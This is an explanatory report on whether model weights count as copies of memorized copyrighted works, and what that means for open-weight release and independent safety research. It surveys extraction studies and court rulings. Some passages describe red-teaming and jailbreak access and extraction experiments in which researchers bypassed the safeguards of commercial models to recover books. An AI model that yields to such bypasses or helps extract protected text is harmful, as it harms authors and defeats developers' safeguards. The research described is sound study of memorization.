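# Copyright liability for memorized training data and independent research on AI safety

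## What do released model weights let researchers do, and where does copyright come in?

An AI model like the one behind ChatGPT is essentially a very large file of numbers and a program that runs them. Some developers keep the file on their own servers, while others publish it for anyone to download. Researchers outside the AI companies use the published files to study how models work internally and to test how they fail. The files may also contain near-exact copies of novels, newspaper articles and song lyrics that the developer used in training, often without asking the authors. If the law treats such a file as a copy of those works, publishing the file means distributing them, and a developer that fears a lawsuit may stop publishing its models.

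### Weights and their release

The model's weights are the numbers in the file. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), a study of AI training, introduces them with the function 2*x* + 5, which has the general structure *ax* + *b* and two parameters, 2 and 5. Changing the parameters to 4 and 7 produces a different output from the same input. A modern model has billions of parameters. To train one, the developer starts with random values, which produce nonsense, then feeds in examples, measures how far the output is from the expected one, and shifts the weights slightly to improve the result. The developer repeats this process an enormous number of times.

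A language model's expected output is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2025), an essay for lawyers on memorization, gives the example of a model trained on fairy tales, which will probably give "time" the highest probability after "once upon a". To write longer text, a program picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

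An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama or DeepSeek's R1, is one whose weights anyone can download. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that these models are usually not fully open source, because most developers who release weights withhold the training data and the training code. Open-weight models made up more than half of the commercially available foundation models (large models that others adapt to their own uses) in 2025, according to *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models*, on the OECD's AI policy site.

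The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets other people use the model only through an online service, where they send text and receive text back. The service also runs other software, including filters that can refuse a prompt or check a reply against a list of copyrighted works before the user sees it. People who download a model's weights get the model without that software. The developer can take the file off a website but cannot recall copies people have already downloaded.

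### Memorization and extraction

Much of what a model learns from its training data is general, such as grammar, facts, and genre conventions, but some of it is much more specific. Cooper and Grimmelmann say a model has memorized a piece of training data when someone could reconstruct from the model, by any means, a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece. Extraction means getting the model to output memorized text verbatim or nearly so. Cooper and Grimmelmann use the term only when a user does this intentionally. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) applies it to training text that a model reproduces in its output, whether or not the user intended it. This wider sense is more convenient.

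The New York Times gave a well-known example in its December 2023 lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. When prompted with part of a Times investigation into the city's taxi trade, OpenAI's GPT-4 continued the article almost word for word for several paragraphs. The main differences were that it wrote "yellow cabs" instead of "signature yellow cabs" and skipped two sentences that mentioned Mayor Bill de Blasio.

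OpenAI replied that the Times had manipulated the model and that ordinary users do not behave this way. But a prompt of a few sentences does not contain the paragraphs that the model produces after it, so those paragraphs must come from the weights. The economist Tyler Cowen joked that if the model infringes, a toothpick must too, since anyone who measures its length finely enough and picks the right code can read the day's lead article off it. But whoever measures the toothpick has to supply the entire article through the choice of where to measure. Cooper and Grimmelmann conclude that memorization happens during training and that extraction only reveals it. A filter can therefore keep memorized text from reaching users without changing the weights.

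Resemblance alone does not show memorization. A user got the image generator DALL·E 3 to draw Darth Vader in a bicycle accident in Telford. The character is recognizable, which may raise a separate copyright problem, but the training data contained no such picture for the model to memorize.

### The ladder of access

What a researcher can learn about a model depends on how much of it they can access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) classifies access using terms from software testing: black-box access allows only queries, white-box access covers the full system, and grey-box access covers the range between them. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed classification for outside testers. The two sets of categories combine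 into a rough scale of increasing access.

| Rung | What the researcher gets | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Text in and out | Prompts and replies | Standard tests; attacks by hand |
| Output probabilities | The model's probability for each possible next token | Better estimates of how often a behaviour occurs, without endless sampling |
| Fine-tuning | Further training on the researcher's own data | A search for harmful abilities that the model does not normally show |
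| Internal activations | The power to read and change the model's intermediate computations | Most interpretability work; attacks on the model's internal states |
| Full weights | The file itself | A lasting copy to run, alter and share |
| Training data | The material the developer trained on | Tracing a behaviour, or a suspicious passage, to its source |

Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes while processing an input. They change with every word, while the weights stay fixed from one prompt to the next.

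The levels of access are only loosely ordered. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues class ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box access, and some companies sell it as a service for closed models. Access to training data is somewhat separate, since a researcher can have all of a model's weights and know almost nothing about the data it was trained on.

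Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations. A researcher might look for a pattern of activations that accompanies lying, suppress it, and see whether the model's answers change. This work requires access to the model's activations, because text and probabilities are only the final outputs.

Red-teaming is deliberate testing of a model to find harmful or unintended behaviour. It can start with the lowest level of access, a chat window. Casper and colleagues argue from earlier experiments that queries alone are unreliable for finding jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behaviour), because a tester can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs. More powerful attacks require fine-tuning the model or access to its activations or gradients, which measure how a small change to an input or a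 weight would alter the result. Charnock and colleagues report that outside testers of the leading closed models often get little more than text.

In principle, researchers can study a model in depth without having a copy of its weights. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which outsiders run any analysis they like on a model that stays on the developer's servers, and which rules out only one activity on their list, copying the weights. In practice, having a copy helps a good deal, because the researcher needs nobody's permission for the next experiment and a colleague can repeat the work on an identical model years later. Researchers can rarely build a substitute, since leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. But copyright law regulates possession of a copy. Possession also helps bad actors, and Bengio and colleagues warn that anyone with the weights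 can strip out a model's safeguards much more easily than a user of a closed model can.

### Copies, derivative works and the main exceptions

In the United States, a copyright owner has the exclusive rights to reproduce the work in copies, prepare derivative works based on it and distribute copies to the public, among others listed in the U.S. Code's *Exclusive rights in copyrighted works* section. The definitions in the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights* describe a copy as a physical object that holds a work in stable form, using any technology, so that someone can perceive or reproduce the work from it, directly or with a machine. Strictly speaking, the copy would therefore be the disk or server that stores the weights, though nearly everyone talks of the weights themselves. A novel can be stored this way even though nobody can read it by looking at the numbers. The Copyright Office compared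 weights to other digital files that encode or compress content, in a passage quoted in the law firm Jenner & Block's summary, *US Copyright Office Releases “Pre-Publication Version” of Report on Copyright Issues*.

A derivative work is a new work based on an earlier one, such as a translation or a film of a novel, and making one requires permission from the earlier work's copyright owner. Some early plaintiffs argued that a model is a derivative work of everything in its training data, which would have given every author in the dataset a claim. US courts have generally rejected that argument, according to *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026). (Lemley has represented AI companies in some of these cases.) The claim that a model is a copy is narrower, because each author has to show that the model memorized their work.

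The Copyright Office took a similar view. In passages reproduced in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *US Copyright issues pre-publication version of 3rd report on AI training* (2025), it reasoned that weights infringe only where the model has retained substantial protectable expression from a work. Where it has, the Office added, later copying of the weights could be prima facie infringement (infringement unless a defence applies), even by people who had no part in the training. This would apply to a university laboratory that downloads the weights. Courts need not follow the Office's view.

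Fair use is the main American defence. A court weighs four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market. In 2025 two federal judges in California held that training a language model can be fair use, with significant limits. A Delaware court rejected the defence for a legal research start-up that had trained its product on Westlaw material. On appeal the Third Circuit also ruled against the start-up, but stressed that the case was not about generative AI, as Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reported. These rulings do not settle whether fair use covers memorized text in published weights. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues expect that analysis to differ from the one for training, because the developer shares the copy with outsiders instead of only using it in-house.

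The European Union has no general fair use defence. Its 2019 copyright directive contains a text and data mining exception, which permits people to copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them automatically. Research organisations may rely on it for scientific research. So may anyone else, including commercial developers, unless the copyright owner has reserved the right, for example through a machine-readable notice on a website. The exception covers copying for the analysis but doesn't permit distributing the copies. Whether it also covers text that remains in the finished weights is contested.

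### Three points of infringement and a chain of claims

Copyright owners can allege that a developer infringed by copying works to assemble a dataset and train on it, that the trained model itself contains infringing copies, or that the model output an infringing copy to a user. More than one hundred suits over generative AI were pending when Lemley and Cooper wrote in 2026, most about training and a growing number about outputs. Courts paid little attention to the trained model itself until November 2025, when judges in Germany and the United Kingdom reached opposite conclusions about whether a model was a copy. US courts had not yet faced the question.

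The status of the trained model is what matters most for open weights. A developer could win every argument about training, and filter every output of its own service, and still be publishing a file that counts as a copy of somebody's book. The concern that this would damage safety research depends on five claims:

1. Courts treat model weights as copies of the works that the model has memorized.
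2. The resulting liability weighs more heavily on developers who release weights than on those who host their models.
3. Developers respond by keeping their weights private.
4. Independent interpretability research and red-teaming lose ground as a result.
5. The legal protections that researchers already have do not prevent the loss.

Courts have begun to rule on whether weights are copies. Developers might close their models in response, but this is uncertain. They would gain little by closing if hosted models carried the same liability, and some may close anyway, for commercial reasons or out of fear of misuse. The damage to research also depends on what access developers would grant once the downloads stopped. Whatever the effect on research, a novelist whose book is contained in a freely downloadable file has the same grievance whether or not the people downloading it are safety researchers.

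## How much copyrighted text do models memorize, and how is it measured?

A model has no index of the works stored in its weights, so researchers test for memorization by giving it part of a text and checking whether it produces the next part. The standard test uses 100 tokens from the training data. The first 50, called the prefix, serve as the prompt, and the text counts as memorized if the model produces the other 50, called the suffix. Fifty tokens is about 37 words, which is long enough that an exact match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

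### Measuring one passage

Many earlier studies had the model choose its most probable token at every step and recorded only whether it reproduced the passage. But most programs choose tokens partly at random, so a passage that fails this test may still appear one time in seven. Jamie Hayes and colleagues proposed calculating the probability that the model produces the passage, a method called probabilistic extraction, and Cooper and colleagues used it to measure memorization across whole books.

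The researcher runs the model once over all 100 tokens. At each position in the suffix, the researcher notes the probability that the model gave to the token that actually comes next. Multiplying these 50 probabilities gives the chance *p* that the model would produce the entire suffix from the prefix:

*p* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₅₀

Because *p* is the product of 50 token probabilities, it is usually tiny. If the model gives every correct token a probability of 0.9, *p* is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. At 0.99 per token, it is about 60%. Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extracted when *p* is at least 0.1%, or about one success in 1,000 tries. Reaching that threshold requires an average probability of about 87% for each correct token in the suffix. This is rare in ordinary prose, since most sentences could continue in several ways.

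The researcher needs the model's probability for each token of a chosen text. A single run supplies all of these probabilities, so the researcher doesn't have to prompt the model 1,000 times. Anyone with the model's weights can compute them, but users of closed models usually cannot.

Cooper and colleagues checked the threshold on text the models could not have memorized. They ran Llama models on four books published in 2025, after Meta had finished training the models. In one, the novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*, only the copyright notice and popular quotations passed, and every other passage had a probability below one in a quadrillion. They also tested Microsoft's Phi 4, whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books, on a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates. It could complete only famous quotations, including verses from the King James Bible and lines from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama.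 The threshold is therefore strict, and the figures are best read as minimums.

Exact matching also misses passages that a model reproduces with a word or two changed. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. Llama 1 13B produces the exact text of one passage 14.3% of the time, but its most likely continuation differs slightly from the book, so the older yes-or-no test would have missed the passage. The chance that the model produces either the exact text or one of two near-exact versions is almost 36%.

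There are more than a trillion ways to change two tokens in a 50-token suffix, so nobody can add up all the near matches. The researchers search only the most likely continuations, so their result is another minimum. When they counted near matches, the share of Wikipedia passages they could extract from OLMo 2 32B, an open model from 2025, rose from 1.42% to 2.57%.

### Two hundred books

Copyright protects particular works, so an average memorization rate over a whole training set is of limited use to an author or a judge. Cooper and colleagues therefore measured memorization book by book. They tested 14 open-weight models, released in 2023 and 2024, on 200 titles from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books. They drew half the titles at random and chose the rest, which included bestsellers, obscure books and works by authors who were suing Meta.

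The researchers tested the first 100 tokens of each book, moved forward 10 characters, tested again, and continued to the end. *The Great Gatsby* required about 27,000 tests. They then calculated each book's coverage, the share of its characters that fall inside at least one suffix the model can produce.

Most of the models had memorized little or nothing of most of the books. The main exception was Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in July 2024. Its extraction rate on random passages from Books3 was only about 0.6%, but it had memorized nearly all of George Orwell's *1984* and about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The table gives coverage at stricter thresholds for *Harry Potter* and for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta.

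| Model | Book | Coverage at *p* ≥ 1% | At *p* ≥ 10% | At *p* ≥ 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

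All three models' training data included Books3, so a book's presence in the training data does not determine how much of it a model memorizes. Memorization also varies widely among models of similar size. Coverage of *The Alchemist* was 49.1% for Llama 3.1 70B, 5.8% for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9% for DeepSeek V1 67B. Within the Llama family, later versions generally memorized more than earlier ones of the same size.

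The figures also depend on how much text the researcher supplies as a prefix. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, coverage in Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes to nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. For other books, coverage stayed close to zero however long the prefix was.

Each test supplies the real text that comes just before the suffix, so high coverage does not mean that anyone can extract the whole book in one piece. Cooper and colleagues tried to recover all of *Harry Potter* from Llama 3.1 70B, starting from the words "Mr. and Mrs. D". The model generated 50 tokens at a time, continuing from its own output. After that start, they intervened only to insert the next chapter heading whenever the model would have ended the text. They obtained a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. They call this an extreme case, and the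 same method would not reproduce most of the books they tested.

These models are now between two and four years old. This year's open-weight models may not resemble Llama 3.1 70B, since models of the same size and period already differed roughly tenfold on the same book. However, the problem may persist in later releases. DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model from August 2025, produced long exact passages from novels in the disputed experiments described below.

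### Books from commercial services

Companies that host their own models train them to decline requests for copyrighted text, and many also filter the replies. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested whether long extracts could get through anyway. They worked with four commercial models in August and September 2025. They supplied only a short opening from each book and counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* they report one run per model:

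| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest near-exact passage | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued the book on request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did so only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards, a difference that may matter in court. Ahmed and colleagues warn against using the figures to rank the models, because they tested each model with different settings.

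*Harry Potter* was also far from typical. The researchers tested eleven books still under copyright, and most runs recovered 10% or less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced nearly all of one other copyrighted book, *1984*. As a control, the researchers used a novel published on July 31, 2025, too late to be in any of the training data, and none of the four models could continue even its opening.

A low percentage can still be a lot of text. The 4.0% from GPT-4.1 is about 3,200 words. That figure doesn't measure how much the weights contain, because the run ended when GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. The researchers found more memorized text when they started from later chapters. Researchers can measure memorization directly when a model's weights are open, but the result for a hosted model also depends on how well its safeguards worked during the test.

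The researchers told the four companies about their results and waited 90 days before publishing. When that period ended in December 2025, the procedure still worked on some of the systems. All four companies have since released newer models.

### The dispute over *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*

In March 2026, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues made much larger claims in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full prose, then gave the models summaries of books left out of the fine-tuning. For each excerpt, they generated 100 texts and compared them with the original. They tested 81 books and reported that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some of them. Fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels alone led the models to reproduce text by more than 30 other authors.

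People considering lawsuits began asking A. Feder Cooper, lead author on the study of 200 books, about these results. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) replied in September that the headline percentages are based on an invalid measurement.

The main objection is that the matches counted can be too short to show memorization. Liu and colleagues count a word as covered if it belongs to any run of five or more words that appears both in a generated text and anywhere in the book. Cooper's example is "two cups on the table", which a competent writer could produce without having read the book. The usual minimum is about 37 words. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, reported coverage was 20–51% even though no matching run from the relevant excerpt was longer than 20 words.

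Cooper also argues that the prompts reveal the answer. The summary in each prompt is about half as long as the excerpt and keeps its names and events in the same order. Liu and colleagues discard any five-word stretch that also appears in the prompt, but this does not remove matches that the model produces by rearranging the summary's words. Given a summary in which Frodo and his companion Sam decide to go down to the marsh, a model may write "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh" and match eight words of the book without having memorized any of them.

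Cooper faults the paper for not running the same procedure on books published after the models' training, a control that would show how many matches arise in these ways. Liu and colleagues ran a different control, fine-tuning the models on computer-generated stories. GPT-4o still scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale*, a result they had described as near-zero extraction.

Cooper accepts the long passages as genuine extraction. The longest run in a single generated text was around 460 words, which is too long to reconstruct from a summary. Cooper also thinks it very plausible that fine-tuning could reveal huge amounts of memorized text. But Cooper rejects the idea that these experiments produce a substitute for the book. The matching fragments are scattered through about 100 times as much text as the book contains, and putting them in order requires a copy of the book.

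The current version of Liu and colleagues' paper does not cite Cooper's note, but it includes several analyses relevant to it. One breaks coverage down by the length of the matching run. When the researchers fine-tuned on one author and tested on others, average coverage was 48.5%, but only 5.6% of the covered words, or roughly 3% of an average book, were in runs of 50 words or more. This supports Cooper's complaint about the headline figure. Extraction from a few books was very extensive, however. In GPT-4o's output, runs of at least 50 words cover 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*.

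The paper also estimates how much coverage arises by chance. Texts generated for one book matched an unrelated book at an average rate of 11.1%, well below the main results. But the prompts in this comparison contained no summary of the book being scored, so the test cannot detect leakage. In a further analysis, how closely a summary resembled its excerpt had almost no correlation with the length of the longest matching run. This is good evidence that leakage does not explain the long runs, which Cooper had already accepted, but it leaves the five-word matches unexplained.

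Another experiment by Liu and colleagues matters more for open weights. Meta published Llama 3.1 405B both as a base model, which continues text, and in a version trained further to follow instructions. The base model reproduced passages of up to 2,680 words verbatim from the test books. Coverage was as high as 92% in the base model but only 10.5% to 24.5% in the instruction-trained version, and the low end of that range is close to chance. After the researchers fine-tuned the instruction-trained version on Murakami, its coverage rose to between 49.7% and 80.3%. The percentages have the weaknesses Cooper describes, but the pattern suggests the instruction training had hidden the memorized text without removing it.

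### What lowers memorization

The best-established way to reduce memorization is to remove duplicates from the training data, because models memorize a text more strongly the more often it appears. Katherine Lee and colleagues found in 2022 that deleting exact repeats cut verbatim memorization about tenfold, according to *Merlin* (2026), a paper on removing duplicate text. Removing duplicates also saves the computing power needed to train on them.

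Near-duplicates are harder to remove. In work that *Merlin* also cites, they contributed about 0.8 times as much to memorization as exact duplicates did. A program that deletes only exact repeats will therefore miss much of the problem when copies of a novel differ by edition or scanning errors. A looser definition of a duplicate catches more of them, but *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) warns that it can also discard otherwise unique documents that share one short passage. Famous lines are especially hard to remove because so many websites quote them. Cooper and colleagues found the same widely quoted passages from *Beloved* in all seven of the largest models they tested.

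In ordinary training data, the effect of repetition on memorization is hard to separate from the effects of a text's other features. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) separated them in *Hubble* by training their own models, with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters, on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. They trained one set on ordinary web text and another on the same text with added material, including passages from books. They chose at random how often each passage appeared, from zero to 256 times. The additions made up 0.08% of the smaller dataset and did not reduce the models' general abilities.

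For the same number of repeats, models trained on the larger dataset memorized less. The finished model had not retained text that was added only in the first quarter of training, while text added in the last quarter was easier to extract than text spread throughout. The larger models memorized passages after fewer repeats. Popular and obscure books were memorized to nearly the same degree when the number of repeats was the same, which suggests that *Harry Potter* stands out in other models mainly because so much of it is copied online.

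Both remedies have drawbacks. Diluting the sensitive text fivefold takes five times as much training data, and about five times the computing power for a model of the same size. Placing a text early in training helps only if the developer has already identified it as sensitive, and other text must then come last. Wei and colleagues also worked at a modest scale compared with Llama 3, which Meta trained on about 15 trillion tokens.

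A developer can also change the training objective. The Swiss developers of Apertus, an open model released in 2025, used Goldfish loss, which leaves selected tokens out of the calculation that adjusts the weights. The model still processes the whole passage but does not learn to predict every word in it, so it is much less likely to reproduce the passage word for word. The developers tested this by adding public-domain books to the training data. *Apertus* (2025) reports that both the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions reproduced these books no better than unrelated ones, however often the text had appeared. This is the strongest of these results for a large model, but the test used deliberately inserted passages and did not survey modern novels.

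Unlearning tries to remove specific material from a trained model. Wei and colleagues tested three methods on their 8-billion-parameter model, trying to erase some of the passages that had appeared 256 times while keeping others from the same collection. All three weakened the model's memorization of the target passages, but they also damaged its memorization of the passages the researchers wanted to keep. None matched a model trained on everything except the target passages. Removing one author's novel after training could therefore damage what the model learned from other books.

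### Why filters do not carry over to downloaded models

On a hosted service, an output filter hides memorized text but leaves it in the weights. The company can update the filter for all users at once. Liu and colleagues often received empty replies from Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a notice naming the book that the blocked text matched.

The developer of an open-weight model can supply a filter and require its use in the licence, but cannot see what happens on other people's computers, and users may be able to remove the filter by deleting a few lines of code. Training a model to decline requests is somewhat more durable because it changes the weights, but the experiment with Llama 3.1 405B shows that further training can bring back much of the hidden text. A developer who wants to reduce the amount of copyrighted text in the weights has to do so before releasing them.

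## Have courts treated a trained model as a copy of the works it memorized?

One court, the Munich Regional Court, has done so twice. It held in November 2025 that two of OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics, and in July 2026 that the models behind the music generator Suno contained copies of six songs. A week before the first judgment, an English judge decided the opposite about the image generator Stable Diffusion. No US court has decided the question.

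| Judgment | Models | Weights | Is the model a copy? | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, London, November 2025 | Stable Diffusion | Open | No | Getty has permission to appeal |
| *GEMA v. OpenAI*, Munich, November 2025 | GPT-4 and GPT-4o | Closed | Yes, of nine song lyrics | Under appeal |
| *GEMA v. Suno*, Munich, July 2026 | Suno v3.5 and v4 | Closed | Yes, of six songs | Not final |

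The Munich judgments rely on the copy theory, which covers only memorized works, rather than the broader derivative-work theory, which covers everything in the training data. For example, Llama 3.1 70B can reproduce less than half a percent of Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*. Kadrey would have a claim under the derivative-work theory simply because Meta trained the model on the novel, but under the copy theory he would first have to show that the weights contain part of it. When Lemley and Cooper prompted the model with the book's opening sentences, at various lengths, it returned only invented text. They conclude that the model contains no copy of *Sandman Slim* in any meaningful legal sense, at least as far as current methods can detect.

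A developer can reduce its liability under the copy theory by reducing memorization, but under the derivative-work theory, only changing the training data would help.

### The derivative-work claim in American courts

In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, a group of artists sued the company behind Stable Diffusion. In October 2023, Judge William Orrick dismissed their claim that the model was itself an infringing derivative work. Three weeks later, Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed a similar claim in *Kadrey v. Meta*. The plaintiffs had argued that Meta's LLaMA models were derivative works because they could not function without the expression extracted from the plaintiffs' books. Chhabria called this argument "nonsensical".

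These decisions follow from how American courts read the statute. A derivative work infringes only if it is substantially similar to the protected expression in the original, which is also the test for a copy. A trained model is a file of numbers, which does not resemble a novel unless someone can extract the novel from it. An author who claims that a model is a derivative work therefore has to prove that it is a copy. Courts have applied the same reasoning to outputs. In May 2026 a New York judge dismissed a claim that everything a music generator produced was a derivative work of the songs in its training data.

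The *Andersen* artists then amended their complaint to allege that Stable Diffusion contained their pictures in compressed form. They quoted a 2022 boast by Emad Mostaque, then Stability's chief executive, that the company had squeezed 100 terabytes of data, about two billion images, into a file of two to four gigabytes. In August 2024 Orrick allowed the case to continue, holding that storage as an algorithmic or mathematical representation did not defeat the claim at that stage. But a judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so Orrick did not decide whether the pictures were in the model or whether weights that held them would be a copy.

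Mostaque's figures help both sides. They come to one or two bytes per image, which is far too little to store most of the pictures, but the model could still have stored a few, particularly ones that appeared many times in the data.

Most of the American rulings so far concern training. In June 2025, two California judges accepted fair use, William Alsup in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and Chhabria in *Kadrey*. Chhabria stressed that the authors had presented too little evidence of market harm. Alsup assumed that Anthropic's models had retained compressed copies of the books, but the authors did not allege that users had received infringing text, and he wrote that they would have had "a different case" if users had. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, the Westlaw case that the Third Circuit decided in 2026, the start-up had built a competing research product, not a generative model. The developers in these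 cases admit copying works for training and defend that copying as fair use. None of the three courts had to decide the separate question of whether the finished weights are a further copy.

### How an American court might decide

Lemley and Cooper point out that the US Copyright Office cited no cases for its view that weights can be infringing copies. They also doubt that the statute's wording can settle the question. An object is a copy only if the work is "fixed" in it, and the statute defines a work as fixed only when the author made or authorised the embodiment. Read literally, that definition means no unauthorised copy could ever infringe. Courts have ignored this problem, but Lemley and Cooper raise it to show that judges will have to rely on the statute's purpose and on precedent.

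Few precedents deal with something that yields a work on some tries and not on others. In 2011 the Seventh Circuit held that copyright could not protect a garden in a Chicago park, because plants change too much to count as fixed. Lemley and Cooper think that decision goes too far. In 1998 the Ninth Circuit held that files describing new levels for a video game infringed the game. The files contained none of its artwork, but a computer could use them to assemble new scenes from the game's own images. However, those images were stored in the game in fixed form, and the software used them predictably.

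Compressed files are a better comparison. A JPEG throws away some of a photograph's detail, and nobody doubts that it is a copy. At the other extreme, Microsoft Word, like Tyler Cowen's toothpick, can produce *Hamlet* only if the user puts in the whole play. The two differ in how much of the original the user has to supply.

Lemley and Cooper apply this reasoning to books. The procedure that recovered *Harry Potter* from Llama 3.1 70B also produced hundreds of pages of *1984* from its first sentence, and the procedure gives the same result every time. They expect a court to find that the model contains copies of both books, or at least instructions so complete that the difference would not matter. They expect a court to find no copy of *Sandman Slim* in the model.

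The hard cases are passages that a model produces once in hundreds or thousands of attempts. Lemley and Cooper think there is probably no copy in the model in such cases. If the model already stored the successful attempt, it would seem to have stored all the unsuccessful ones too, and a single file would then contain more texts than there are atoms in the observable universe. On their view, the model holds ingredients, and the copy first exists when the model generates it.

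They recognize the difficulty with this. Suppose a model produces the memorized passage once in 1,000 tries and any other particular continuation once in 100 million. The memorized passage is then 100,000 times as likely as any other continuation, so it is hardly just one possibility among many. A program that searches for the most probable continuation will often return the passage on the first attempt, even when repeated sampling rarely produces it.

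Cooper and Grimmelmann consider whether any chance of reproduction, however small, makes a model a copy, but they say that a model has memorized a work only when the probability of reproducing it is high enough to rule out coincidence. Lemley and Cooper agree with this standard for memorization. They think copyright law requires more, because a model may contain the information needed to produce a work without containing a stable copy of it.

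They predict that a court will find a copy only if someone can extract the work with relatively little effort. The forecast is somewhat more credible because they would prefer a different rule, based only on what models output. The test is awkward for open weights, though, because extraction methods keep improving. A developer could publish a model that doesn't count as containing a copy of a novel because current methods can't easily extract it. If researchers found an easy way to extract the novel a year later, the same file would count as containing a copy, and people would already have downloaded it.

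A finding that the weights contain a copy would not end an American case. The copy would be prima facie infringing even if it covered only part of a book and no user ever prompted the model for it. But the developer could argue that a copy nobody can practically retrieve is too trivial to matter. Courts usually reject that kind of argument, and no court has applied it to a case like this. The developer could also claim fair use. Lemley and Cooper think many of the arguments that succeeded for training would apply to a copy that stays dormant in the weights. One difference is that the model is usually a commercial product, or the basis of one, and the Supreme Court gave commercial purpose more weight in a 2023 decision about Andy Warhol's portraits of Prince.

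### The Munich judgments

GEMA collects royalties for composers, lyricists and music publishers in Germany. It sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which ChatGPT reproduced when simply asked for them. The court reasoned that texts this long and complex could not match by chance, and concluded that the models contained the lyrics. It held that both the memorized lyrics and the outputs infringed, and ordered OpenAI to stop, to disclose information about its use of the songs, and to pay damages. OpenAI's appeal was pending when Lemley and Cooper wrote.

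The Suno case was harder because the evidence was less direct. GEMA sued over the music, but not the lyrics, of six songs, including "Daddy Cool", "Forever Young" and the refrain of "Mambo No. 5". Suno had trained its models in the United States on millions of recordings taken from YouTube, bypassing a technical restriction on downloading. According to an account of the judgment published by Conventus Law, GEMA's prompts contained only a song's lyrics, its title and a description of the style. GEMA repeated each prompt 4 to 176 times and submitted outputs in which the original melody was recognisable.

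Suno replied that its weights contained only learned patterns and had room for less than 1% of the training data. This did not answer GEMA's case, which concerned only six songs. The court noted that models retain a work better the more often it appears in the training data, as Suno itself had said of popular songs. Suno also argued that GEMA had provoked the resemblance by entering the complete lyrics. The court answered that lyrics constrain a song's rhythm but do not determine its melody, since a composer could set the same words to entirely different music. It reasoned that the original melody in any output must therefore have come from the model.

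In the OpenAI case, the Munich court described the lyrics as taken over completely. Audio models discard detail by design, so in the Suno case the court applied a significantly looser test and asked whether recognisable content from the song had survived, without requiring an exact copy. It found memorization in a new recording with a recognisable tune, whereas the extraction studies of books count only verbatim or near-verbatim text.

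In both cases the developer relied on the text and data mining exception, and the court accepted that it applies to AI training in principle. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* explains that the court divided the process in the Suno case into two phases. The exception covers copies made while converting works into a form the computer can analyse, but not copies that remain in the finished weights, because those serve no further analysis. The court also refused to extend the exception to memorization by analogy, because authors would lose control of their works and receive nothing in return.

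The court also said that if current technology cannot prevent memorization, training on protected works falls outside the exception altogether. Developers can reduce memorization, but Lemley and Cooper doubt that anyone can eliminate it. If higher courts adopted this reasoning, a developer in Germany could not rely on the exception to train a large model on copyrighted works, even if it had respected every author's opt-out. Suno would have lost on this point anyway, because the court held that Suno had no lawful access to recordings it obtained by bypassing YouTube's download restriction.

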